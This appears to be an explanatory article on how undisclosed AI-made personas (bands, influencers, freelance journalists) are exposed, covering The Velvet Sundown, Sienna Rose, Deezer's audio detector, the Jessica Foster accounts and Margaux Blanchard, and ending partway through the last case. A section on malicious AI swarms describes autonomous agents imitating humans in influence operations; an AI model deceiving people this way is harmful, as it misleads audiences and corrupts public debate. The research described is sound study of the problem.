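# How Undisclosed AI Personas Are Exposed, and What That Means for Disclosure Rules

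## What an undisclosed AI persona is and what it means to expose one

An undisclosed AI persona is a band, influencer, journalist, news site or online commenter that someone presents as human but makes or runs with artificial intelligence (AI). Its face, voice, words or music come wholly or largely from AI, and it has no label or description identifying it as AI. The person or organisation that runs the persona is its operator. Exposing a persona means showing publicly, with evidence, that it is made or run with AI.

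People have published under invented names for centuries, and computer-generated characters have had social media followings since 2016. The cost of making these characters fell around 2023. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes the older method, in which artists built a character in 3D modelling software and rendered it frame by frame. An operator now writes a brief with a name, age, city and backstory, then adapts an image model to a set of reference pictures so that the same face appears in hundreds of posts. Another program synthesises the voice, and a language model can draft the captions and answer direct messages.

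In August 2026, Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles. That same month, Instagram renamed an older label "AI-generated profile" and said it would limit the reach of accounts that feature an AI-made person without it, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. The two companies gave almost the same reason: people dislike learning that AI generated a profile that had seemed human.

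### What falls outside the definition

Openly virtual characters are not undisclosed personas, because their audience knows they are virtual. The best known is Lil Miquela, a singer and model on Instagram whom Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou created with computer-generated imagery. Rijo recounts that the account began posting in April 2016 without explanation, and that a staged "hack" in April 2018 finally revealed that the character belonged to Brud, a Los Angeles start-up. If AI had made the pictures, the account would have counted as an undisclosed AI persona for those two years and as an openly virtual character since.

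The placement of a disclosure also matters. A line on an agency's website doesn't inform a follower who sees only the posts. Some disclosures are hard to classify. Rijo mentions a Guess advertisement in the August 2025 print edition of *Vogue* that used an AI-generated model and disclosed this only in small print. The small print is still a disclosure, though a poor one.

A deepfake, in the everyday sense, copies the face or voice of a real person, who can come forward and deny having said the words. An investigator looking into an invented persona has no such person to rely on. EU law uses the term more widely. The AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, the European Commission (2026) takes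 "existing" to include whatever "can plausibly exist", and it counts realistic AI-generated avatars and personas among the "persons". A video of an invented influencer can therefore be a deep fake under the Act although it copies nobody. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI system professionally, need not intend to deceive anyone.

Real people commonly use AI under their own names, which is different from publishing under an AI persona. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied a detector, software that estimates whether AI made a piece of content, to 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector marked about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. In a hand check of 200 marked articles, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed any AI use. Readers may fairly feel misled, but a columnist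 with a real byline is still a person who can answer a complaint and lose the job.

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identity (who posts) from articulation (who composes the words). The paper studies "cyborg propaganda", in which an app sends thousands of supporters AI-written messages, each fitted to the supporter's own style, to post from their own verified accounts. The identity is real, but the articulation is synthetic. In an old-fashioned troll farm, paid staff write by hand as made-up characters, so only the identity is synthetic. With an undisclosed AI persona, both are usually synthetic.

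### How much the software does

Kunst and colleagues argue that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, rely on a distinction between humans and bots that cyborg campaigns evade. AI personas are also hard to classify as one or the other, because the share of human work behind them varies greatly and the audience cannot see it.

In *Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real*, Moore (2026), who works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes running an unlabelled AI-made student on TikTok. Moore prompted every video personally, spending half an hour a day and $100 in credits. According to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), many political campaigns instead let AI generate posts in bulk and have human operators select, edit and place them.

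Other operators automate nearly all of the work. Doublespeed, a start-up funded by Andreessen Horowitz, uses AI to generate both accounts and posts, and a human does only the last 5% or so as "touch up" work, according to 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*. The company's website advertised that its system imitates natural use on physical devices so that the content appears human to the platforms' algorithms.

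Beyond that lies software that decides for itself what to post and whom to answer. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warned of swarms of AI agents, systems that act online with little human direction, working together and imitating human social life. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, have since set out a ladder with four levels:

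1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. Several accounts keep distinct identities and push the same line, but people still direct most of what they do.
3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate aims and share out the tasks among themselves.

As of October 2026, they saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and they expected mixed teams of people and AI to come first. That finding is about coordinated swarms. A single account that replies by itself is much easier to achieve, and an outsider would struggle to tell it from one with an attentive owner.

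Researchers have not agreed on when such an account becomes a bot. *Exploring social bots* (2024) collects definitions that range from any account under software control to accounts with only partial automation, and defines a bot as an account "automated enough" to produce content or interact. A law needs a more precise definition. A rule that requires bots to identify themselves could cover software that posts on its own but miss Moore's hand-prompted student, although viewers see an unlabelled, AI-made face in both cases. A rule about AI-made content could cover both.

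### Three questions an exposure can answer

An investigator can ask whether AI made the content, whether the claimed person exists, and who the operator is. People tend to treat these as one question, but a hypothetical example shows why they should be kept separate.

According to her streaming profile, Ruth Tolley is a retired ferry captain from Hull who sings sea ballads. A listener runs three of her songs through an audio detector, which rates them all as almost certainly AI-made. Even if the detector is right, Ruth Tolley may be a real person who typed her own verses into a music generator and released the results under her own name.

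Suppose instead that nobody has tested the songs, but a reporter calls the ferry companies and the licensing authority and learns that no Captain Tolley ever served. This shows that the biography is false, but the voice could still belong to a session singer who made up a more interesting past, as performers did long before AI.

Even if the captain fails both checks, we still won't know who collects the royalties. It could be a student at home or a company with four hundred other singers. Starting with the payment records might identify the operator as, say, a firm in Leeds, but it wouldn't show whether the captain is real, since the firm might manage a real person.

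To expose Tolley as an AI persona, then, an investigator has to show both that AI made the songs and that the singer is invented. The audience doesn't need to know the operator's name, but a regulator can hardly impose a fine without it. A truthful confession from the operator can establish all three facts.

The new platform labels mainly address whether the person exists. Spotify says its badge is about the artist's public identity, "not about how the music was made". Artists can disclose AI use in the music through separate credits, which they fill in themselves. Spotify's reviewers check the name and imagery on a profile for signs of a photorealistic AI-generated identity, so if Ruth Tolley were a real person, she should get no badge even if all her songs were generated. Instagram's label applies where the featured person is "generated or substantially created with AI", as quoted in Net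 Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*. MediaPost notes that human creators who use AI tools but still show themselves do not need the label.

Neither label, as the companies describe it, identifies the operator. This is a gap because one operator can run many personas, and an investigator who exposes only one leaves the rest running. 404 Media reported in *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* that Doublespeed managed at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts, using more than 1,000 smartphones.

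### From first doubt to action

An exposure usually starts with somebody's doubt, and then somebody publishes evidence. The operator, a company with relevant records or an independent check may confirm it. A platform or publisher may then label, demote or remove the persona's work.

Suspicions that something was made by AI are easy to raise and often wrong. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge together whether images, videos and audio clips are real. On 285 posts for which the submitter already knew the answer, the community was right 72.3% of the time. It misjudged real items more often than AI-made ones, taking 55 of the 166 real items for AI (33%) and 24 of the 119 AI-made items for real (20%). The odds of misjudging a real item also rose over the year of the study. Members argued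 mostly from how an item looked or sounded, and only about 4% of the comments that gave reasons traced an item back to its source.

Those were single items, and a persona with a year of posts and a biography gives an investigator much more to check. Even so, false positives (real work or real people wrongly marked as AI) are common enough at this stage that a thread full of suspicious comments cannot count as an exposure. Published evidence counts as an exposure because other people can test it. The time to exposure therefore runs from a persona's first public appearance to the first published evidence, regardless of when the platform acts.

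The order is not fixed, and sometimes the platform acts first. Spotify's reviewers can badge a profile on their own initiative, after which the company notifies the artist, who may disclose or appeal. A listener who taps the badge can see whether the artist volunteered the information or Spotify made the decision. Spotify's announcement does not promise to show the evidence, so the public may not learn the reasons for a decision. Some exposures are never confirmed, because the operator stays silent and nobody else has the records.

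### Who investigates

Listeners and users often raise the first doubts, based on little more than what they see, hear and find through a search engine. Journalists can take steps that most users won't, such as calling an alleged employer, questioning a seller or asking the operator for comment. MediaPost's article on Instagram's new policy mentions recent investigations of AI-made creators by *Wired*, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, lists accounts that platforms removed after its reporting, including AI-generated influencers.

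Academic researchers tend to search many accounts for shared patterns. This can reveal a network that would not be visible from any single profile, but *On Capturing the Narrative* cautions that such studies are often retrospective and hard to use in real time.

Platforms and AI companies start with better evidence than any of these. A platform can see logins, devices and payout details, and an AI company may hold records of what a customer asked its model to write. But they also choose where to look and how much to publish. Spotify, for example, is starting with artists above a certain audience size, so smaller profiles will be checked later or not at all. Rivals who sue have an interest in the result, but a lawsuit can force the release of documents and testimony that a reporter could only request. Sometimes the evidence comes from someone else, as when 404 Media relied on an anonymous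 hacker for its look inside Doublespeed.

### The personas that stay hidden

The known cases are all personas that were exposed, because one that nobody ever doubted leaves no article, court file or removal notice to study. The exposed personas were probably more careless or more popular than the rest, or often sold things to people who later complained, and better-run personas may not show the signals that gave them away. Any average of their times to exposure will also be too short, because it leaves out every persona still running. Covert experiments, in which researchers plant personas and count who notices, provide more direct evidence about those that escape detection.

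## AI bands: audio detectors and missing musicians

The rock band The Velvet Sundown released its first album, *Floating on Echoes*, on 5 June 2025 and its second, *Dust and Silence*, on 20 June, according to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025). Its Spotify page named four members, including a singer and "mellotron sorcerer" called Gabe Farrow. Stereogum's *AI-Generated Psych-Rock Band The Velvet Sundown* noted that the band had more than 400,000 monthly listeners within a month of its debut. *Streaming the Unseen* (Gerber, 2025) reports that the band went on to top Spotify's Viral 50 chart in several countries.

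Many of those listeners came across the band by chance. MusicRadar reported that its songs were in more than 30 popular playlists run by anonymous curators. In *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?*, Dalla Riva describes a listener who searches Spotify for music about the Vietnam War, shuffles a playlist full of Creedence Clearwater Revival and the Rolling Stones, and takes the occasional Velvet Sundown song for an old track they don't know. After enough plays, Spotify's algorithm starts recommending the band to others. The playlists seemed to come from only a few accounts, and Dalla Riva suspected that the people behind the band ran those accounts too, but had no proof.

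The recommendations also reached people who looked the band up. The earliest doubt on record is a Reddit post, which VIVE's *Meet Velvet Sundown, the Viral AI Band on Spotify* (2025) dates to 25 June, 20 days after the first album. The post suggested that AI had made the band's music, biography and pictures. Dalla Riva, a musician and writer, checked the claim, agreed with it, and posted the findings on TikTok, where they got about 20,000 views. A writer at the trade publication Music Ally saw the video and wrote about the band, and Rolling Stone then covered it too.

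The evidence at this stage was mostly missing information. MusicRadar got no Google results for any of the four members. The band's biography quoted praise from Billboard that looked invented. Stereogum noted that the song credits listed only the band's name. PC Gamer's *Psych-rock band The Velvet Sundown racks up well over 400,000 Spotify listens* (2025) reported finding no way to reach the musicians or a manager. A new band that used stage names and disliked publicity might have left some of these gaps, but it would hardly have left all of them while gaining hundreds of thousands of listeners.

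One piece of evidence came from the sound. The streaming service Deezer had labeled *Dust and Silence* with a notice that "some tracks on this album may have been created using artificial intelligence". Deezer had begun showing such notices to listeners that month. The press reports don't give the date of this notice, so Deezer's software may have flagged the album before anyone on Reddit did.

### The false spokesman

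By 1 July a man calling himself Andrew Frelon was using an X account to insist that the Velvet Sundown was a real band that never used AI. PC Gamer's reporter replied to one of his posts and suggested a video call. Frelon had nothing to do with the band. According to Blunt, he had noticed that the band was missing from social media and converted an unrelated account, created in March, into what looked like its official one.

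Bullshit Hunting's *A Free OSINT Lesson* reconstructs what Frelon did next. He directed journalists to a Gmail address he had made up. He generated pictures of the band with ChatGPT, and news outlets published them. He then told very different stories in telephone interviews with the Washington Post and Rolling Stone. In the Rolling Stone interview, published on 2 July, he dropped the denial, said the band used the AI music generator Suno, and called the project an "art hoax".

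The X account linked from the band's Spotify page then contacted Rolling Stone, disowned Frelon and asked for a correction. On 3 July Frelon admitted the impersonation in a Medium post, saying he had wanted to expose gaps in how journalists verify sources. Rolling Stone changed the interview's headline and added an update at the top. Press Gazette's *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard* quotes the update. Other outlets still carried the false story when Webworm's *Rolling Stone Gets Hoaxed About a Hoax* appeared. Dalla Riva's essay, written before the hoax was revealed, treats the interview as the band's own admission.

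Frelon's central claim, that AI made the music, was right, but he had no inside knowledge of it. A confession that fits what everyone already suspects is easy to accept, and this one also supplied details that reporters had no other source for, such as the use of Suno. Reporters could have asked him to prove that he controlled the band's Spotify page, for instance by changing a line of the biography while they watched, which an impostor couldn't do.

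The real admission came on 5 July in a statement on the band's official accounts. The statement, which named nobody, called the band a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction" and said that AI had helped to compose, voice and visualise it. Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* dates the statement to 3 July, but The Fader, writing two days after it appeared, gives the date as 5 July and treats the disavowal of Frelon as a separate, earlier event.

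The band did not lose its audience after it was exposed. Monthly listeners rose from about 300,000 at the time of the first Reddit post to over 1.4 million, and a third album came out on 14 July. In September 2025, UPM's *AI impact on the music industry* (2025) found that the band's Spotify biography included the admission and that its biggest song had more than 3 million plays. People who hear the band on a Vietnam playlist probably won't learn what it is unless they open the biography.

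### Sienna Rose

Nobody has made a comparable admission for Sienna Rose, a soul singer with no known concerts or music videos. Listeners had alleged AI use since the singer's debut in 2024, according to The Star's *Is your new favourite singer AI?*, but the question reached a much wider audience on 12 January 2026, when the actress and pop star Selena Gomez used one of the songs in an Instagram post. The BBC investigated within days and counted at least 45 tracks uploaded between 28 September and 5 December 2025, or about two every three days. FBC News reprinted the BBC's report as *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026).

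The output alone is weak evidence, because a singer might release years of stored recordings at once. The Instagram account, by then deactivated, had shown a series of oddly similar headshots. The strongest evidence came from Deezer, which told the BBC that its software had flagged "many of her albums and songs" as computer-generated. Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, a Deezer research scientist, explained that music generators introduce errors that people cannot hear but that are "easy to spot if you do a few mathematical operations".

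Listeners had pointed to a hiss running through the songs, which the BBC presented as the quirk that Deezer detects. Listening for hiss is a different test from Deezer's, and many human recordings also have hiss. Deezer's software looks for a pattern of frequencies left by artefacts, which can sound like hiss when they are strong but don't have to be audible for the software to detect them.

The BBC estimated that Sienna Rose's songs earned £2,000 a week in royalties. Several appeared to credit Broke, an American independent label whose website did not list Rose. Another label, Nostalgic Records, listed Rose and described the singer as "London-based". The BBC contacted both labels, and Broke had not replied by publication. The BBC acknowledged that Rose might be a real singer who avoids attention, or one who records under a pseudonym because of a contract dispute.

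In September 2026 the profile was still on Spotify with about 438,000 monthly listeners, down from roughly 3 million in January, according to the music distributor RouteNote (2026). No verifiable performer had come forward, and the operator was still unknown. There is good evidence that AI made much of the music, but the case that the singer is invented rests on what is missing, such as a verifiable performer. Two labels may know whether the singer is real.

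### How Deezer's detector works

Deezer's researchers published the core of their method in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). The method relies on how many music generators turn a compressed description of a song into sound.

A generator of this kind first produces a short sequence of numbers that summarises the music. A second component, the decoder, expands this sequence into a full recording, which may need 48,000 values per second. It works in stages, using upsampling or deconvolution layers. Each layer in effect inserts zeros between the existing values, then smooths over the gaps with a small filter. A layer's stride is the number of values it produces for each value it receives.

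When a decoder layer inserts zeros between values, the signal's spectrum (how much energy it has at each frequency) repeats at regular intervals further up the frequency range. The signals inside a decoder usually have a strong constant component, which appears in the spectrum as a peak at 0 hertz (Hz), so every repetition includes a copy of that peak. The filter that follows typically covers only a handful of values and is too simple to remove all the copies.

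If a layer receives r values per second and has a stride of k, the peaks appear at

**n × r Hz, for n = 0, 1, 2, … up to k/2, rounded down.**

A layer that receives 6,000 values per second and has a stride of 8 puts out 48,000 values per second, with peaks at 0, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 Hz. Real decoders stack several layers, and each one copies the peaks left by earlier layers. EnCodec, a widely used decoder with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, should leave 161 peaks, or one every 150 Hz at 48,000 values per second.

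The formula does not depend on the song or the training music. To test this, the researchers trained the same decoder design four times, using three music collections and different random starting points. The peaks appeared in the same places each time and differed only slightly in height.

The detector looks for these peaks as follows:

1. It computes the spectrum of many short slices of a track and averages them. Notes come and go, so the melody blurs into a smooth slope, while the peaks stay put and remain visible.
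2. It finds the lowest points of the averaged curve within a sliding window and subtracts them as a baseline. What remains is mostly narrow peaks.
3. It keeps only a limited band, for example 5,000 to 16,000 Hz. Most of the melody lies below the band, and MP3 compression removes much of what lies above it. In the example with a stride of 8, this leaves the peaks at 6,000 and 12,000 Hz.
4. A simple classifier, a logistic regression, gives each frequency a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that AI made the track.

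The last step, a classifier, is simple enough for a person to check. It has about 10,000 weights, compared with 20 million in a rival neural network. Anyone, including a musician who wants to contest a verdict, can plot them to see which frequencies led to it.

### Accuracy on clean, altered and unfamiliar audio

On unaltered audio, the method is close to perfect when its training data covered the generator. It recognised every test track from Suno v3.5 and from one version of Udio, another commercial generator, and correctly classified 99.97% of real tracks. It also caught nearly all the songs from two older versions of Suno that were absent from its training data. But it caught only 39.83% of songs from a second version of Udio, which was also absent. The researchers suspect that Udio changed its decoder design between the two versions. According to the theory, such a change would make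 the method fail.

*AI-Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), an earlier paper from the same team, had already warned against trusting high scores. The researchers passed each of 25,000 real tracks through several decoders to make synthetic versions with the same tune and file quality, so the detector could not succeed by learning, say, that classical music tends to be real. Its accuracy was 99.8%, but this fell when the researchers applied ordinary edits and compression to the files, in some conditions drastically. The detector began to pass AI music as real, but still recognised real music almost without fail. It apparently looked for known traces of AI generation and classified a track as real whenever it found none. If other detectors work like this, a flag is much stronger evidence than a clean result.

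*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), written with Deezer's research team, fixes part of this weakness. Some edits multiply all the frequencies in a track by the same factor, which moves the peaks away from the positions the classifier relies on. The new detector plots the spectrum on a logarithmic frequency scale, where this multiplication becomes a sideways shift. It then slides a template of the expected peaks along the scale to find the best match, whose position also shows how far the track was altered. On altered songs from Suno v5, it reached an F1 score of 0.986, while the older method reached 0.675 even after training on altered songs. F1 combines the share of AI songs that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect. The fix covers only this family of edits, and the detector still needs retraining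 for each new generator, though this takes less than five minutes on a home graphics card.

In *Beyond Artifacts*, Han, Wen and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,543 songs from recent generators, including Suno v5 and v5.5, and found that existing detectors missed many of them. Their own detector relies less on decoder traces and examines the singing, audio effects and song structure, which it weights differently for each track. Its F1 score was 18.5 points higher than that of the best existing detector. It is hard to say whether these musical cues will remain useful for longer than decoder traces, because developers have every reason to make the singing and song structure more human.

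False alarms matter as much as misses. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on a collection of more than 361,000 tracks. Deezer's public method scored 97.6% on unaltered audio, and several neural networks scored over 99%. The researchers then used 8,672 human recordings uploaded before 2010, well before today's generators existed, to test the detectors they had trained. Deezer's method correctly identified 94.4% of the recordings as human. The next best identified 79.8%, and most identified fewer than 60%, including networks that had been nearly perfect on the main test. Those detectors would probably flag many songs in a musician's 2005 catalogue as AI-generated. However, Deezer's method missed a lot of music from some unfamiliar generators, so its good result here may partly reflect a general tendency to label music as human.

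A detector's accuracy also depends heavily on the source of the music, so no single figure can describe it. In *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026), the public Deezer method caught 96.8% of Suno tracks but only 33.2% of tracks from an older collection covering nine generators. It wrongly flagged 2% of the real music from one archive and 21.1% of a set of real tracks from the web that Oh included as hard cases.

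None of these tests involved the system that flagged Sienna Rose. On the page that accompanies their code, *AI-Music Detection* (2025), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues note that the published method is only one component of Deezer's working detector. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the full system is 99.8% accurate, missing about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. The company applies its tag to whole albums to reduce errors further. A flag on several albums by the same artist, as with Sienna Rose, is therefore stronger evidence than a flag on one song.

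### Songs that are partly AI

A yes-or-no detector can't accurately label a song in which a person sings over AI-made drums. For *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) took 240 professionally produced tracks with a separate recording of each instrument. They passed some instruments through an AI decoder, left the others unchanged, and mixed them in every possible combination. They then measured how much of each mix's sound energy came from the processed instruments.

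An ordinary detector was more than 99% accurate on songs that were entirely human or entirely AI. On songs that mixed the two, its typical score stayed near 0.05 out of 1 as long as the AI parts supplied less than half the energy, and rose to about 0.97 only when they supplied more than nine-tenths. A score of 0.05 could therefore come from a fully human song or one that is 40% AI. A second model, trained to estimate the AI proportion directly, was off by 7.6 percentage points on average.

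Drums and guitar also left clear traces, while vocals and bass were hard to detect. This is a problem for anyone investigating a persona, because an invented singer is mainly a voice. A detector might well miss a synthetic voice over a human band, but could flag a real singer with a fully synthetic band. The experiment passed real recordings through a single decoder, so results may differ for commercial generators. But *MUSEBENCH* found a similar weakness in Deezer's public method, which missed 36.8% of human songs that an AI model had reworked, although one neural network detected them all.

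### Uploads and platform rules

Deezer's detector also provides the best available count of how much AI music reaches a streaming service. When the company introduced the tool in January 2025, it reported about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, a tenth of new uploads. The share rose to 18% by April and about 34% by November, when the daily number had reached 50,000. In June 2026 Deezer received about 90,000 a day, and on peak days they made up more than half of new uploads.

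Few people hear fully AI-generated music. It accounts for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its catalogue. The typical AI track seems to exist so that bots can play it and generate royalties. The personas The Velvet Sundown and Sienna Rose are exceptions because real people sought them out and sometimes loved them.

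Deezer is partly responsible for the low share of streams. It tags AI albums for listeners and keeps the tracks out of its editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations. It also withholds royalties for fraudulent streams. In July 2026 it announced that it would also take down AI tracks that are used for streaming fraud or that nobody has played for six months. An AI band can still have a page and fans on Deezer, but it can't grow through Deezer's recommendations as the Velvet Sundown did through Spotify's.

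Spotify has been slower to act. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in August 2025 Spotify was not labelling AI music, while YouTube, Meta and TikTok were taking steps to do so. In January 2026 Spotify told the BBC that it was not always possible to draw a simple line between AI and non-AI music, and that it neither promoted nor penalised tracks made with AI tools. Its "AI Persona" badge, announced that August, covers the artist's identity, not the music.

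Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, has the strictest rule. In January 2026, it announced a ban on music made wholly or in substantial part by AI and asked users to report tracks they suspect.

Ruth Tolley, the imaginary ferry captain with the sea ballads, shows how much these policies differ. If she is a real person who generated her songs with AI, Deezer should tag the album, Bandcamp should remove it, and Spotify should leave her profile without a badge. If she is an invented character with an AI-generated face, and a hired singer recorded her songs in a studio, Spotify should badge her profile, while Deezer and Bandcamp have no reason to object to the music.

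Bandcamp's rule is also the hardest to apply. Detectors do worst on the partly AI songs that "substantial part" is meant to cover, and an artist who is wrongly flagged loses the whole release. Dugelay and colleagues recommend treating a detector's score as one signal for a human reviewer, because a wrong flag can do lasting damage to a musician's income and reputation.

### From the generator to the operator

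Decoder traces differ from one generator to another, so Deezer can often tell which one made a track. But everyone who uses the same generator gets the same traces, so a teenager's birthday song and a fraud ring's upload can look identical to the detector. The traces don't show who typed the prompt, wrote the lyrics or owns the artist profile. Oh therefore warns that this kind of benchmark does not establish authorship or intent.

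A better detector would not identify the people behind a band, because that information is in company records rather than in the sound. The generator's owner may know which customer made a song, and a label has a contract with someone. The Velvet Sundown reached Spotify through the distributor DistroKid, according to Dalla Riva. A distributor needs an account holder it can pay royalties to.

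## Invented soldiers and journalists: checking whether the person exists

Investigators can find out whether a persona is a real person by asking someone who would know whether one of its claims is true, a method much older than AI. An army can search its service records for a soldier. If an article quotes a wedding officiant in Chicago, a reporter can look for the officiant's website or customers. An editor can ask a new writer for a video call, although an operator could hire an actor to take it. To pay the writer, an accounts department needs a legal name and a bank account, which an invented person doesn't have.

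A missing record matters only if a real person would probably have one. If an army can find 99 of every 100 real soldiers by name, an empty search is 100 times as likely for an invented soldier as for a real one. But if one in five real freelance writers has no trace online under their byline, an empty search is only five times as likely for an invented writer, so an investigator needs more evidence.

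### Jessica Foster

The Instagram account of "Jessica Foster" showed a blonde US Army soldier in pictures with Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Lionel Messi. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026) dates the first post to 27 November 2025. By early March 2026 the account had about a million followers, and nothing on it disclosed the use of AI.

The pictures contained mistakes that soldiers could recognise. Diaz (2026), in Fast Company's *The most popular MAGA influencer you’ve never heard of*, reports that military veterans and users of the conservative forum Free Republic noticed that the name tape on Foster's combat uniform read "JESSICA", although American soldiers wear their last name. A Washington Post investigation, also published by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI*, found insignia that variously made Foster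 a staff sergeant, a graduate of the Army's Ranger school and a one-star general. In one picture Foster addressed a "Border of Peace Conference", apparently a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. The Daily Beast's *MAGA men humiliated after being duped by AI foot fetish model* pointed out that a Super Bowl picture featured the Kansas City Chiefs, who had not reached the playoffs that season.

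These mistakes show that the pictures are false, but a real woman could have put her own face into invented scenes. The Post therefore asked the Army, and a spokeswoman said officials could find no records of Foster. This is strong evidence that Foster was not a soldier, though it can't rule out a civilian who used the name for fun or money.

The Army's answer also came late, confirming what others had already worked out. Spanish media had covered Foster after the account posted fake pictures of a White House reception for Messi's football team, and by early March some had reported that the character was AI-generated. Fast Company followed on 11 March, Indicator on 13 March and the Post later that month. The first published evidence came from the pictures, a little over three months after the first post.

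The operator did not answer the Post's questions, but the account then posted a new picture of Foster aboard a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. Meta, which owns Instagram, did not respond to the Post either. Soon afterwards, the company confirmed that Instagram had removed the account for violating its policies, according to Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*. Nobody has publicly identified the operator.

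### What OnlyFans verified

Foster's Instagram profile directed followers to an account that sold pictures of feet on OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with makers of pornography. According to Diaz, the site's rules say that every account must have a verified human behind it, and that any AI-generated content must resemble that person and carry an "#AI" tag.

OnlyFans gave two different answers about the account. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, report that when Silverman asked the company whether it knew the account was using synthetic images, a spokesperson replied that the account belonged to an ID-verified creator. Silverman then subscribed and found photographs that seemed to show a real woman who kept her face hidden. Later in March, a spokesperson told the Post that OnlyFans had removed the account for breaking its rules, which require all creators to be verified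 human adults. By then, Foster's Instagram profile linked to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows AI models and labels them as "generated or enhanced".

Both answers may be true. A real adult can pass an identity check and then publish as somebody who doesn't exist, and OnlyFans may have decided only later that this broke its rule. Or the original check may have been faulty. The company did not explain the change in either report.

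An identity check of this kind shows only that somebody presented an acceptable document. That person may not be Jessica Foster, or even the one running the Instagram account, because an operator could pay a model to open the OnlyFans account and pose for the photographs. A digital credential proving that an account holder is human would have the same limitation. OnlyFans presumably knows whose document it accepted, which could help identify the operator, but it has not published the name.

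### The other accounts

Foster's account was one of ten that Indicator found in early March. Together they had nearly 3 million followers. Others included the supposed police officers "copgirlpiper" and "copgirlmira". All ten posted fake pictures with celebrities to attract followers, then directed those followers to paid adult content, usually on Fanvue. None disclosed that the woman was AI-generated.

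About two weeks earlier, Indicator's *How AI-generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* had described half a dozen similar accounts with roughly 1 million followers. One received more than 3.2 million likes for a set of fake gym pictures with the wrestler John Cena. In response, Meta removed the accounts that had posted celebrity pictures but left up many other unlabelled AI influencers. When Silverman sent the company the ten new accounts, a spokesperson said Meta would review them. Nine were still online on 13 March. Indicator now lists 14 Instagram, Threads and Facebook accounts with more than 3 million followers that Meta removed after its reporting.

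Checking each persona by hand takes longer than making new ones. Aruba Today's *Fervent and fake* reports that American media have found hundreds of AI-generated pro-Trump influencers, some in military fatigues or dressed as immigration agents. An army press office can check whether one soldier exists, but it would struggle to check a new list every week.

Foster's pictures also outlasted the account. On 1 November 2026, an X account in the name of Anna Blackwell posted a picture of a woman in Army uniform beside Trump. Lead Stories published its *Fact Check* (2026) the next day. Its staff had run a reverse image search and found articles about Foster, some of whose pictures the Blackwell account seemed to reuse. They then compared the uniform with the Army's guide, which calls for a knee-length skirt and low brown pumps. The woman in the picture wore a much shorter skirt and black high heels.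 X listed the account as based in Nigeria and created in July 2026, with seven username changes.

The earlier exposure made this check much faster, because anyone who searched for the picture could find the articles. The two accounts may have had different operators, since anyone can copy a picture from Instagram.

### Margaux Blanchard

In April 2025, Business Insider published two first-person essays by Margaux Blanchard, one about remote work and one about having a first child at 45. Over the following months, the same byline appeared on articles about Disneyland fans for SFGate, weddings inside video games for Wired, mental health services for Naked Politics, streetwear for Cone Magazine and journalism in Guatemala for Index on Censorship. *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025), an investigation for the trade publication Press Gazette, traced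 the byline to at least these six publications.

Wired found out first, through its payment system. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* recounts that the writer could not supply the details the system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the article through two AI detectors, which both rated it as probably human. Wired concluded that the story was an AI fabrication after a closer look and more correspondence. The magazine later admitted that it had published the article without a proper fact-check or a senior editor's review, which first-time contributors should generally get.

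Wired removed the article two weeks after publishing it in May, but publicly said only that the piece did not meet editorial standards. Other editors had no way to learn that the writer might be invented, and the pitches continued. If Wired had published its reasons at the time, the exposure would have come almost three months earlier.

In early August Blanchard offered an article to Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, which specialises in long-form reporting. The article would describe Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secretive training ground for death investigators. Furedi thought the pitch read like ChatGPT but was otherwise perfect for Dispatch. He could find nothing about the town, so he asked how Blanchard had heard of it.

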